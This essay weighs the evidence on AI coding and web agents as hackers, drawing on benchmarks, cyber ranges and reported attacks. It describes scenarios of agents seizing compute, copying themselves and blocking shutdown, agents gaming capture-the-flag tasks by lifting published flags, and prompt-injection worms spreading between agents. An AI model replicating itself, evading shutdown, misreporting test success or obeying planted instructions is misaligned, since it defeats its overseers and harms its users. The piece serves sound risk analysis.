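# Coding and Web-Browsing AI Agents as Hackers: The Case For and Against Concern

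## What is the concern, and where did it come from?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text and computer code. A developer turns one into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again with little human help. A web-acting agent operates a browser or a whole computer by reading pages, clicking, typing and filling in forms. Most people use these agents for ordinary tasks such as fixing software or filing expenses. Breaking into computer systems also consists largely of reading code, running commands and trying login forms, and since 2021 researchers and AI companies have asked how much of that work agents could do.

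Attackers can also hijack someone else's agent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this separate problem alongside the use of agents for attack and defence.

### Four claims that people run together

Warnings about AI hackers tend to bundle four claims, and a reader can accept the mildest while rejecting the most alarming.

The mildest claim is that agents help people hack. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a task with AI help than without it. The natural test is a trial in which two groups attack the same practice targets, one with the agent and the other with only a search engine and free hacking tools. If the group with the agent gets no further, the claim fails, however impressive the agent's answers look. Uplift may also depend on the person's skill. An agent might help a beginner a lot and save an expert a few hours,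 or it might do little for a beginner who can't tell good advice from bad.

A stronger claim is that agents carry out attacks by themselves once a person has named the target and the goal. This matters mainly because skilled intruders are scarce and need rest. If agents can stand in for them, the volume of attacks depends on how much computing the attackers can pay for. Logs of a real break-in carried out without human help between steps would be good evidence for the claim. Runs that stall until a person steers them would count against it, as would agents that succeed only where nobody is defending. The claim is about how well agents can attack when told to. Whether they would attack without being asked is a separate question.

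For stolen money to buy compute (the processing power needed to run or train AI models), an attack has to bring in more than it costs, the bank has to fail to recover the money, and a cloud company has to accept the thief as a customer. A thief can instead break into someone's cloud account or AI service and run language models at the victim's expense, which the security industry calls LLMjacking. The best evidence would be an investigation that traced one theft from the victim's account to a bill for rented processors, but the evidence made public so far is less complete. In November 2026 CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). This is evidence that attackers with AI help have reached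 money, but it doesn't show what they spent it on.

The last claim is that an agent could use the compute to spread copies of itself. Researchers use the term autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, for the ability to obtain money and compute, install copies, and adjust when a plan fails. If an agent had this ability, arresting the person who started the attack would no longer end it. Whether the agent could be stopped in another way depends largely on where its model runs. The discussion around *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a scenario in which an agent hacks into a supercomputer cluster and perhaps starts extra instances of itself, but then stops working because OpenAI bans it from using the model. A developer can't cut off an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download its parameters and run them on their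 own machines without the developer's supervision. A convincing demonstration would therefore need an agent that sets up working copies on new machines and keeps them running while the owners of those machines try to remove them. If the copies stopped running when the first bill came due, that would be evidence against the claim.

The four are not strictly sequential steps, since an agent that can seize machines directly does not need money. Evidence for one is also poor evidence for another. A trial in which beginners hack better with an agent does not show whether the agent could hack alone, and an agent that can empty a bank account may still be unable to keep a copy of itself running for a week.

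### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders rarely get what they want in a single step. Their target might be, for example, a dental practice with a dozen staff, a booking website and an office manager who pays the bills online.

The intruder starts by searching the internet for organisations with something exposed. The dental practice's booking site runs on software with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw. A flaw with no patch yet is a zero-day. The one at the practice is an N-day, because the software's maker announced it and published a fix in the spring, but nobody at the practice installed the fix. The intruder can get in through that flaw, or more simply with the receptionist's password, which she also used at a shop whose customer list later leaked.

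An intruder who gets in often needs more access. The receptionist's account opens only the appointment diary, so the intruder looks for a way to gain privileges, that is, to act as an administrator. The intruder then moves through the network, from the front-desk computer to the server with the patient records and the computer the office manager uses for banking. Finally, the intruder may copy the records and threaten to publish them, lock the files for ransom, or change a supplier's account number so that the practice's next payment goes to the wrong account.

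Researchers test agents on these stages separately or together. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text, and the task usually covers one or two of the skills. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks and defences, so an agent can attempt the whole sequence. Range results are better evidence of whether agents can attack by themselves, since an agent can be good at breaking into systems but very bad at deciding where to go next.

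### What people thought possible, from 2016 to 2023

Automated hacking is older than language models. Xu and colleagues trace one of its roots to the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which programs built for the purpose found and exploited flaws without human help. From 2020 onward, according to their survey, general language models began to pick up tasks from a few examples, look things up and use tools.

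OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code from the code-sharing site GitHub, prompted the first careful look at what coding models meant for security. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reported attempts to misuse it. Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs, but it could write some of the parts, including code that encrypts every file in a folder, as ransomware does. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than rudimentary scanners that check code against a list of known mistakes, and the team found no case where it beat them. It had no advantage over an ordinary language model in writing phishing emails. The team also watched online forums, where they saw enthusiasm for coding models and no talk of using them for malware.

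They concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", but they expected stronger models to do so. Scanners miss flaws in a program's logic, such as a missing check on who may open a page, because no general rule describes them. The team thought sufficiently capable models would excel at finding these flaws. They trusted usage limits and monitoring for abuse to contain the threat in the near term, but warned that these measures might not keep pace with better models.

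*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind that review, which the team adapted from safety engineering. An analyst lists the hazards, scores each for severity (minor to catastrophic) and probability (frequent to improbable), and uses the two scores to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Nobody knows the probabilities for a new kind of system, so the team first measured what Codex could do. It handled relationships among two or three variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed every test that involved several processes running at once.

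Khlaaf and colleagues rated the use of Codex by a state or group to help build aerospace or weapons systems as catastrophic in severity but improbable, which their scheme treated as acceptable with management review. They rated the risk of Codex repeating an honest programmer's bugs as worse, and unacceptable until they added controls. Both ratings fit the measurements, but the weapons rating was reassuring because the model was incompetent, so it would not hold for a better model. They recognised this and called for continuous re-evaluation.

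Codex could only write code, but WebGPT, which OpenAI described in December 2021, could take limited actions on the web. It answered questions by searching through a text-only browser and quoting what it found. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) worried more about a model gaming its own training than about criminals. They wrote that if the model could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and training would reinforce this behavior once the model stumbled on it. They judged the risk "very low" because the model could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links. They acknowledged, citing a science-fiction novel, that a capable enough system could escape such limits. They proposed that the burden of proving safety should rise with the capability of any model that gets web access, even during training.

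Nine months later another company, Adept, dropped the restriction on which that judgement rested. Adept, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, announced a model that worked through a Chrome extension and could see the page, click, type and scroll. *ACT-1* (2022) describes demonstrations that included a task in Salesforce, a customer database, which would normally take ten or more clicks but which the model did from one typed sentence. The model was slow enough that Adept sped up the videos. The company acknowledged that such systems could do harm, either through misuse or by not doing what users want, and promised to use human feedback and deploy in stages. Clark (2022), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 303*, remarked that an AI taking multi-step actions on a computer is exactly the kind that safety researchers worry about.

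Reactions in the LessWrong discussion of *ACT-1* were split. The person who posted the announcement called it just a cool demo, not much better than WebGPT. A reply pointed out that ACT-1 had access to the user's browser, which should give it far more openings for malicious actions, and another participant wanted to reopen the old debate about "boxing", or sealing an AI system off from the outside world. ACT-1 showed only modest skill, but even a modestly skilled agent could do harm in a browser logged in to someone's email and bank. ACT-1 did not last, and most of the team joined Amazon in 2024, according to VIPS's *Adept ACT-1*, a set of course notes that credits ACT-1 as a direct influence on later computer-operating agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

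By spring 2023, people were describing the whole sequence from web access to money to computers. The blog essay *How AGI can conquer the world and what to do about it* (2023) describes a web-connected system that obtains a credit card under a false identity, earns money from small online jobs, and spends it on a cloud account that gives it a stronger foothold. The system earns the money rather than stealing it, but the scenario otherwise matches the compute claim.

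In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023), a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, extrapolated from trends in benchmarks, hardware and data to the large models of 2030, and expected them to be superhuman at coding and hacking. He thought hacking would improve along with coding, and that models could search large codebases more conscientiously than people do. His argument that has probably aged best is that, because it is easy to check whether an exploit worked, a model can practise on open-source software and become very good at hacking before it attacks a real target. He guessed that a 2030 model would work at five times human speed (with a range from half to twenty times), and that its developer would own enough hardware to run it for 1.8 million years' worth of human-speed work.

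Autonomy was the weak point in Steinhardt's forecast. He roughly guessed that the model could run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At five times human speed, that means a person would step in every several hours. Such a model could attack large numbers of targets in parallel, but people would still be involved.

His companion essay, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), adds human-level planning to the hypothetical model and describes four scenarios, two of which depend on hacking. In one, a user asks the model to collect every fact it can about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Its drive for more information overrides its safety training, and it breaks into machines with AI chips to run more copies of itself, then attacks infrastructure so that nobody can shut it down. In the other, a government trains a model to spread through hijacked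 computers towards a single enemy. The model makes smaller versions of itself to fit weaker machines. Some of these are no longer restricted to the target, and the versions that copy themselves indiscriminately crowd out the rest.

Steinhardt then checked whether enough hardware existed. He assumed that the model needs at most $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations for each word-fragment it processes, and that human speed is about four fragments a second. One copy therefore needs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, and 2,500 copies need $10^{18}$. CoreWeave, a mid-sized cloud company, already had at least 3,500 top-end chips with a combined capacity of $3.5 \times 10^{18}$, so control of under a third of them would be enough. Using hijacked home computers looked much less feasible. The systems engineers he consulted estimated that spreading a large model across consumer machines would be roughly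 a thousand times less efficient, which raised the requirement to $10^{21}$, while his estimates for a plausible network of hijacked machines were nearer $10^{18}$. Assuming the hypothetical model existed, he gave each scenario between 3% and 20% odds that something like it was possible. After looking into the details, he concluded that hacking was harder than he had expected, which moderately lowered his overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

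### Where people stand in late 2026

People who see a present danger can now point to reported attacks. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), Google's threat analysts reported in November 2026 that attackers let agents run whole stages of live attacks. They also reported at least one case in which nobody intervened between the release of a software patch and a working attack on the flaw it fixed. The FBI warned the same month that a freely available agent tool lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters". Google's findings call for some care because it advertised its own defensive product alongside them, but the FBI has no such commercial interest. These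 warnings concern both agents that help people attack and agents that attack by themselves, but they do not establish that any agent has bought compute or copied itself.

The view that agents produce faster versions of old attacks draws on the same Google report. The attackers still rely on stolen passwords and outdated systems, and their agents leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to spot. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes the attackers' methods as pretty much the same as before. If so, the old advice to install updates and protect passwords still works.

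How reassuring that is depends on how quickly the victim installs updates. Suppose the dental practice does so once a month. That was just about good enough when attackers needed several weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. If they need a few hours, the practice is exposed for most of every month to an attack that involves no new technique. A firm that updates within the hour has much less to fear from the change.

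Some people expect defenders to gain more than attackers because defenders can search for flaws too. A program's owner can run agents on the full code before release and repair what they find. AI companies have begun to organise this work. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) lists OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose model reportedly found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in an early preview. But each repair reaches the public as a patch, and attackers now use agents to work out from the patch where the flaw was. A defender's discovery therefore helps users only if they install the fix before an attacker's agent has done this.

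## How does skill at coding and browsing become skill at hacking?

Using a patch to locate the flaw it fixed is close to ordinary programming work. A programmer with a bug report reads the code, guesses at the cause, runs a test, reads the error and revises the guess. An attacker follows the same steps for a different purpose. Suppose the dental practice's booking site crashes whenever a patient's surname contains an apostrophe. The programmer would try to stop the crash, while an attacker would take it as a sign that the site mishandles what visitors type, and try other inputs to learn what else it will do. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a review by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in attacks, describes effective hacking as a similar cycle of observation, hypothesis and test.

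If the two activities share a loop, a model should get better at hacking as it gets better at programming, even if nobody trains it to hack. Anthropic reported this in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to attack software, and thought the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Tarun Koyalwar, who works for the security company ProjectDiscovery, quotes that statement in *Watching Agents Work* and thinks his own tests support it. He told general-purpose models to hack practice websites without giving them any method. They mostly guessed the type of flaw from the look of a page, and were usually right. Outsiders can't check what went into Anthropic's training data, though, so the claim about Mythos Preview rests largely on the company's word.

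Records of agents in hacking exercises are also consistent with coding and browsing skill carrying over to hacking. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps in 1,435 attempts by six models at capture-the-flag tasks. About half the steps were reconnaissance, 19% were working out what was wrong and only 15% were the attack itself. In every category except web tasks, the attack consisted mostly of writing and running a program.

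Skill at coding and browsing transfers only partly to hacking. A programmer usually has the source code and a test that fails in the same way each time. An outside attacker may see only what the site sends back, which can be a blank error page. A clumsy test may also alert the site's owner.

### What the tools add

An early agent shows what each tool contributes. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built it from OpenAI's GPT-4 and 91 lines of code, and had it try to exploit known flaws in real software ("one-day" is another name for an N-day).

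Codex could write a program but didn't see what happened when it ran. An agent that runs its own code sees the result of each step and can do things that are impractical by hand. One flaw in the test set depended on an online shop handling several requests at nearly the same moment. The agent placed a test order, noted the details the shop required, and wrote a program to time the requests.

The browser gave the agent access to everything behind a form or a login, which is most of what an attacker wants on a typical business website. An agent with web search can also find the advisories that software makers usually publish when they announce a flaw, and the demonstrations of the attack that researchers often publish.

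The harness affects how well an agent changes course when an attack fails, and the one built by Fang and colleagues was too simple to help much. Without a description of the flaw, the agent tended to settle on one kind of attack and try variations of it for the rest of the run. The usual remedy is to run several agents. A later paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, reports that single agents struggle to explore many possible flaws and to plan far ahead, and that a team of agents could exploit flaws nobody had described to it. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces the paper's abstract in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*.

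### The first experiments

The same group had already drawn attention in February 2024 with a simpler test, reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They set up 15 practice websites with known kinds of flaw and told a GPT-4 agent to hack them, without saying which flaw each site had. The agent had a browser, a command line and six public documents about web attacks. It got five ten-minute attempts per site, since a real attacker needs to succeed only once. It hacked 11 of the 15 sites at least once.

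Single attempts succeeded 42.7% of the time. If every site had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the agent would have succeeded at least once in five tries on about $1 - (1 - 0.427)^5 = 94\%$ of the sites. It succeeded on only 73% because it failed every time on four sites, so retrying helped only on the others.

Much of the GPT-4 agent's performance depended on the documents and detailed instructions the team supplied. When the team removed both, the agent succeeded on only two of the 15 sites (13%). The older GPT-3.5 succeeded on one site with full support, and eight open-weight models succeeded on none. The team also tested the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

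In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), security researcher Chris Rohlf pointed out that conventional tools already find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by brute force, and that the team had not compared its agent with any of them. He added that the team had not described the practice sites well enough for anyone to judge how hard they were. Both complaints seem fair. He also emphasized that the agent found only one flaw across 50 real sites, but that result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 50 had a flaw to find.

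The April study tested AI agents on 15 real flaws in open-source software, 14 of them from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Given the catalogue's description, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries. Its success rate on a single try was 40%. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models exploited none even with the description. Two widely used free scanners also found nothing, though several of the flaws were of kinds they can't handle.

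Fang and colleagues read the drop as showing that the agent could exploit flaws but not find them, which is partly right. But without the description, the agent still identified the correct flaw in a third of cases, and it exploited only one of those. So besides pointing to the flaw, the description probably helped the agent carry out the attack, either directly or by leading it to something else that helped.

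### Was the agent looking up the answers?

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, argued that the agent relied on exploits already published online. Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of their 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those 11, so it could not have been reciting from memory. But the agent had web search, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official catalogue entries linked to them. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without internet access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. He concluded that the agent was an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that combined existing material, and that the study gave no evidence that it could work out an exploit for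 itself.

He could not prove that the agent had copied anything, since the team withheld its prompts and logs and his own trial covered only one flaw. But it was the team's responsibility to rule out copying, and it could largely have done so by running the agent without the search tool. Later work shows that the worry was justified. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score on hacking exercises from 12.59% to 24.07%, but several of its answers came from published solutions. In their own data, only 62% to 87% of the correct answers, depending on the set of exercises, had logs with evidence that the agent had carried out an attack.

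A better test would use flaws from after the model's training and cut off the internet. Anthropic's researchers ran such a test in June 2026, using 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). Each model received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the program before and after the fix, a comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short advisory. The source code is secret, so the models had to work from the compiled program.

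Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws, which it proved by crashing the machine. For eight of them, it also built a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. Opus 4.8, a commercially available model, triggered 15 with its safeguards off but completed no exploit. The team reran the submissions on fresh machines and checked for cheating. A companion test on 18 fixes to the Firefox browser also produced eight working exploits without internet access, but it is weaker evidence because Xiao and colleagues don't say that all those flaws postdate the training data. Anthropic was testing its own product, so an outside replication would be useful, but memory and web search can't explain the Windows result.

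The patch told the models where to look, so those eight exploits are not discoveries. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Sean Heelan gave two agents less help with the attack itself. He gave them a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, for which no public exploit existed. Both agents worked out how to read and change the program's memory by reading its source code, debugging and trial and error, and they solved most of his challenges in under an hour. As for discovery, the security company Forescout reports that its researchers used AI agents to find four unknown vulnerabilities in the program OpenNDS, including one that the company's own manual analysis had missed. People chose the target and built some of the tools, so the agents did not work alone, but nobody could have looked the flaws up.

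Rohlf was right about the evidence in 2024, but his objection no longer holds as a general claim about what the best models can do. Retrieval was also less reassuring than he made it sound. The dental practice loses its records whether the exploit is original or copied, and an experimental self-spreading program in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) exploited three flaws newer than its model by reading public advisories as it spread. Rohlf accepted that language models can join existing tools together and scale up work that used to take a lot of labour. He didn't think this changed the balance between attackers and defenders, but it seems to matter a good deal for an owner who is slow to install patches.

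### Knowledge, reasoning and small models

Hacking requires both knowledge, such as which version of a program has which flaw, and reasoning, which means deciding what to try next based on the last result. An agent also has to get the details of each command right, and a model that knows a great deal about hacking can still fail at this.

*PentestChain* (2026) describes a "knowledge-execution gap" across the research literature, in which small and mid-sized models describe an attack correctly but can't carry it out with their tools. The gap was already visible in February 2024, in tests by Fang and colleagues. OpenChat 3.5, a small open-weight model, attempted the correct kind of attack about a quarter of the time but never completed one, because it couldn't use what the site sent back. Koyalwar found much the same among 2026 models. He read 54 failures by hand and judged that only one came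 from not finding the flaw. In 46, the agent was already attacking the right flaw but couldn't finish the attack.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. They ran five open-source hacking harnesses, all with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, against 50 known web flaws. Each agent first had to identify the flaw. If it couldn't, the team told it which flaw it was and let it try the attack. On their own, the agents identified 48% to 58% of the flaws, depending on the harness. In 51 cases across the experiment, an agent missed the flaw but exploited it once told what it was.

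The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues required the agent to give the flaw's exact catalogue number, while Koyalwar counted the flaw as found if the agent attacked the right thing. An agent could suspect the correct form on the correct page and still fail the stricter test, which depends partly on remembering catalogue entries.

The same experiment also gives a rough measure of how much looking things up helps. The five harnesses exploited between 48% and 66% of the flaws without a library of verified exploit templates and between 62% and 90% with it, an improvement of 8 to 24 percentage points. That is a large gain, but the agents exploited around half the flaws without any template. They may have done so partly from memory, since all the flaws were public and the models could have seen them in training.

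A harness can supply missing knowledge, so it can also make a small model perform like a larger one. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested this on 12 Linux machines, each with one planted weakness. The agent started with an ordinary account and had to become an administrator. Two small open-weight models, with seven and eight billion parameters, each solved one machine. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, solved five.

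The small models tended to fail by repeating commands, inventing tools that didn't exist and ignoring useful results already on the screen. A one-line hint about where to look helped one of them solve one more machine but didn't help the other, which could find the right part of the system but couldn't turn the hint into a command. The researchers then added reference documents, a checklist of things to inspect, a shorter history, and prompts that made the model reason before each command and analyse each result. These additions helped the small models little without the hint, but with it each solved eight of the 12 machines, as many as GPT-4o solved with the hint alone.

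The combination works because each addition covers a different weakness. The hint narrows the search, the documents supply missing facts, and the forced analysis makes the model examine a result before it acts again. The forced analysis contributed most, which suggests that the small models were failing to examine results as well as lacking facts. The result is limited because a machine counts as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three runs, and because an attacker may not have a hint. GPT-4o was also well behind the best models by 2026, and larger models gain from the same additions. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters reached ten out of 12.

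Training can put the skill into the model itself. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a model with only four billion parameters that first learned from records of attacks on generated practice machines, then practised with automatic checks on whether it had succeeded. It scored 93.3% on 12 test scenarios held back from training. Steinhardt had expected models to practise this way.

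Elaborate harnesses matter less for strong models. Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits with little more than a command line and a text editor. According to *Cochise* (2026), researchers have gradually replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones as models improved, but the extra structure still helps small models. So testing a small open-weight model on its own can badly understate what it will do once someone builds a good harness around it.

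### What agents still do badly on the web

Web tasks were the exception in the study of capture-the-flag attempts, because the agent couldn't carry out the attack just by writing a program. It also had to navigate a site designed for people. In April 2024, one successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate a WordPress site. The agent failed completely on another application because it tried to use forms and buttons before taking the actions that would make them available. Rohlf thought a better connection to the browser would easily fix this.

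Two years later, agents still fail because of surprisingly mundane mistakes. In Koyalwar's tests, one agent worked out a whole attack correctly but failed because it encoded a single character in a form wrongly. Another read the right web address from a file, then sent its requests to the wrong one 24 times in a row. These agents wrote web requests as text, so their mistakes are only indirect evidence about agents that click and type on a visible page. Koyalwar also warns that his scores are a minimum, since the agents might have succeeded with another run or a larger budget.

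Agents also struggle with long, messy output. Yu and colleagues found that agents lost track of their target when scanning tools returned pages of text. The effect depended on the harness. In a larger test with 70 flaws and the exploit templates supplied, GPT-5 exploited 77% in a harness that kept its components' records separate and 64% in one with a single shared memory. The shared memory filled up with error messages, which may explain the gap, but the two harnesses also differ in other ways. The shared-memory harness worked well for attacks that needed only a few requests. Harnesses that kept a map of the whole site were better at comparing what two accounts could see, which is how an attacker discovers, for example, that one patient can open another's records.

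All of this happened without active defences, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On real networks, the difficulties add up over a longer attack. Irregular, whose data run to November 2025, found that models wrote correct commands but, in long operations, often lost track of the network's layout or couldn't choose a new route when one was blocked. Newer models may do better, but this weakness matters more in an intrusion than in most exercises because a real attack may involve thousands of actions.

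Browsing also puts the agent's own user at risk, because the agent may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a page. Fang and colleagues noted this danger in 2024. In *AgentWorm* (2026), researchers built an attack that spread from agent to agent in OpenClaw, a widely deployed agent system, and 63% of attempts succeeded.

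## How far do agents get in simulated attacks?

Exploiting a flaw on a practice website tests only one stage of an intrusion, and a mistake at a later stage can waste the earlier work. Testers began with single puzzles, which are cheap to run and easy to score, and have since moved to simulated networks.

### What a capture-the-flag score measures

In a CTF benchmark, an agent gets a target, some tools and a limit on time, steps or money. A program checks whether the text the agent submits matches the hidden flag, and the solve rate is the share of tasks with a match. Cybench, a widely used benchmark of professional-level challenges, also breaks challenges into subtasks so that testers can see how far an agent got. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) points out that each Cybench challenge involves a single machine, so a high score does not show how well an agent moves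 through a network.

Scores on these benchmarks rose quickly. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, which come from a competition for students. When Milner and colleagues ran six newer models on the same benchmark in 2026, the median model recovered the flag in 79% of its attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has a harder set of expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports slightly different figures from AISI's test of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, which scored 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, a gap too small to show which model is better.

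In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory) reported tests of models available by the end of January, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models quickly solved the easy and medium Cybench tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at debugging their own attacks. AISI's expert-level results came two months later. They involve different tasks, so they don't directly refute the finding, but they suggest that these limits were specific to that generation of models.

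Agents sometimes submit a correct flag without carrying out an attack. Of the 1,056 correct flags that Milner and colleagues traced, 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers accepted, and 16.2% had neither an attack nor sound reasoning to support them. On Cybench, the unsupported share was 31%. In one Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it took the flag from the organisers' published solution on GitHub. When the team counted only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the ranking changed.

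Badly built puzzles seem to have inflated these scores more than memorisation, the usual worry about benchmarks. Of the unsupported flags, 151 were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. But the method can miss memorisation, because if a model remembers a published solution and carries it out step by step, the log shows a real attack.

Fresh challenges are a better check for memorisation. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused benchmark and 6.3% on challenges from live competitions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, dropped from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Newer challenges may also be harder, so memorisation may not fully explain either drop.

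Low scores can also mislead. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) gave ten models three tries each at ten virtual machines of low to moderate difficulty. They split each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold, and gave credit for each one an agent reached. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary runs, no agent took full control of any machine.

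This result is weaker evidence against capable AI hackers than it looks, because the team excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). That probably ruled out some of the strongest models. The team also stopped every run after 60 steps, though a longer limit might not have helped these models much. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to get lost, repeat failed commands or start again.

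A stronger model's success can depend on its budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a long task that GPT-5.5 could not solve reliably with 2.5 million tokens but solved on every attempt without the limit. Milner and colleagues allowed $3 per attempt, and their median model recovered only 36% of the flags on Cybench. Some of the failures may have come from the spending limit, and an attacker who expects to steal thousands of dollars would have reason to spend more.

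### Attacking a whole network

AISI has built two cyber ranges to test whole attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with roughly the network access that a receptionist's password would give, and AISI tells it to attack. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

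Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, and AISI later gave the result as three of ten. In May, AISI published results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten.

Small gains in reliability matter a lot over so many steps. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that an agent never recovers from a failed one. If it succeeds at each step with probability $p$, it finishes the range with probability $p^{32}$. To finish 30% of the time it needs $p \approx 0.963$, and to finish 60% of the time it needs $p \approx 0.984$. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the number of completed attacks. This calculation is crude, since it predicts an average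 of about 18 steps for the weaker agent, while Mythos Preview managed 22 in April, probably because its failures were concentrated in the later steps.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally reliable, a gap that large in the newer one's favour would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of that network and never finished. The newer version was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

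Performance on the ranges also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. So an attacker with more money would probably achieve higher completion rates than those published, at least on networks like these.

Results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the company ran with OpenAI, including ten long scenarios in which the agent must plan an attack, carry it out and recover from its own mistakes. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. In 2025, Irregular found that models often lost track of the network in long operations. The new scores suggest that this weakness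 has shrunk considerably.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, but perhaps not by much. In 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months on its cyber tests, and a later comparison found smaller gaps. The later comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, anyone will be able to run an agent that capable without a developer monitoring its use.

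### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, timing experts on over a third of them and asking experts to guess for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

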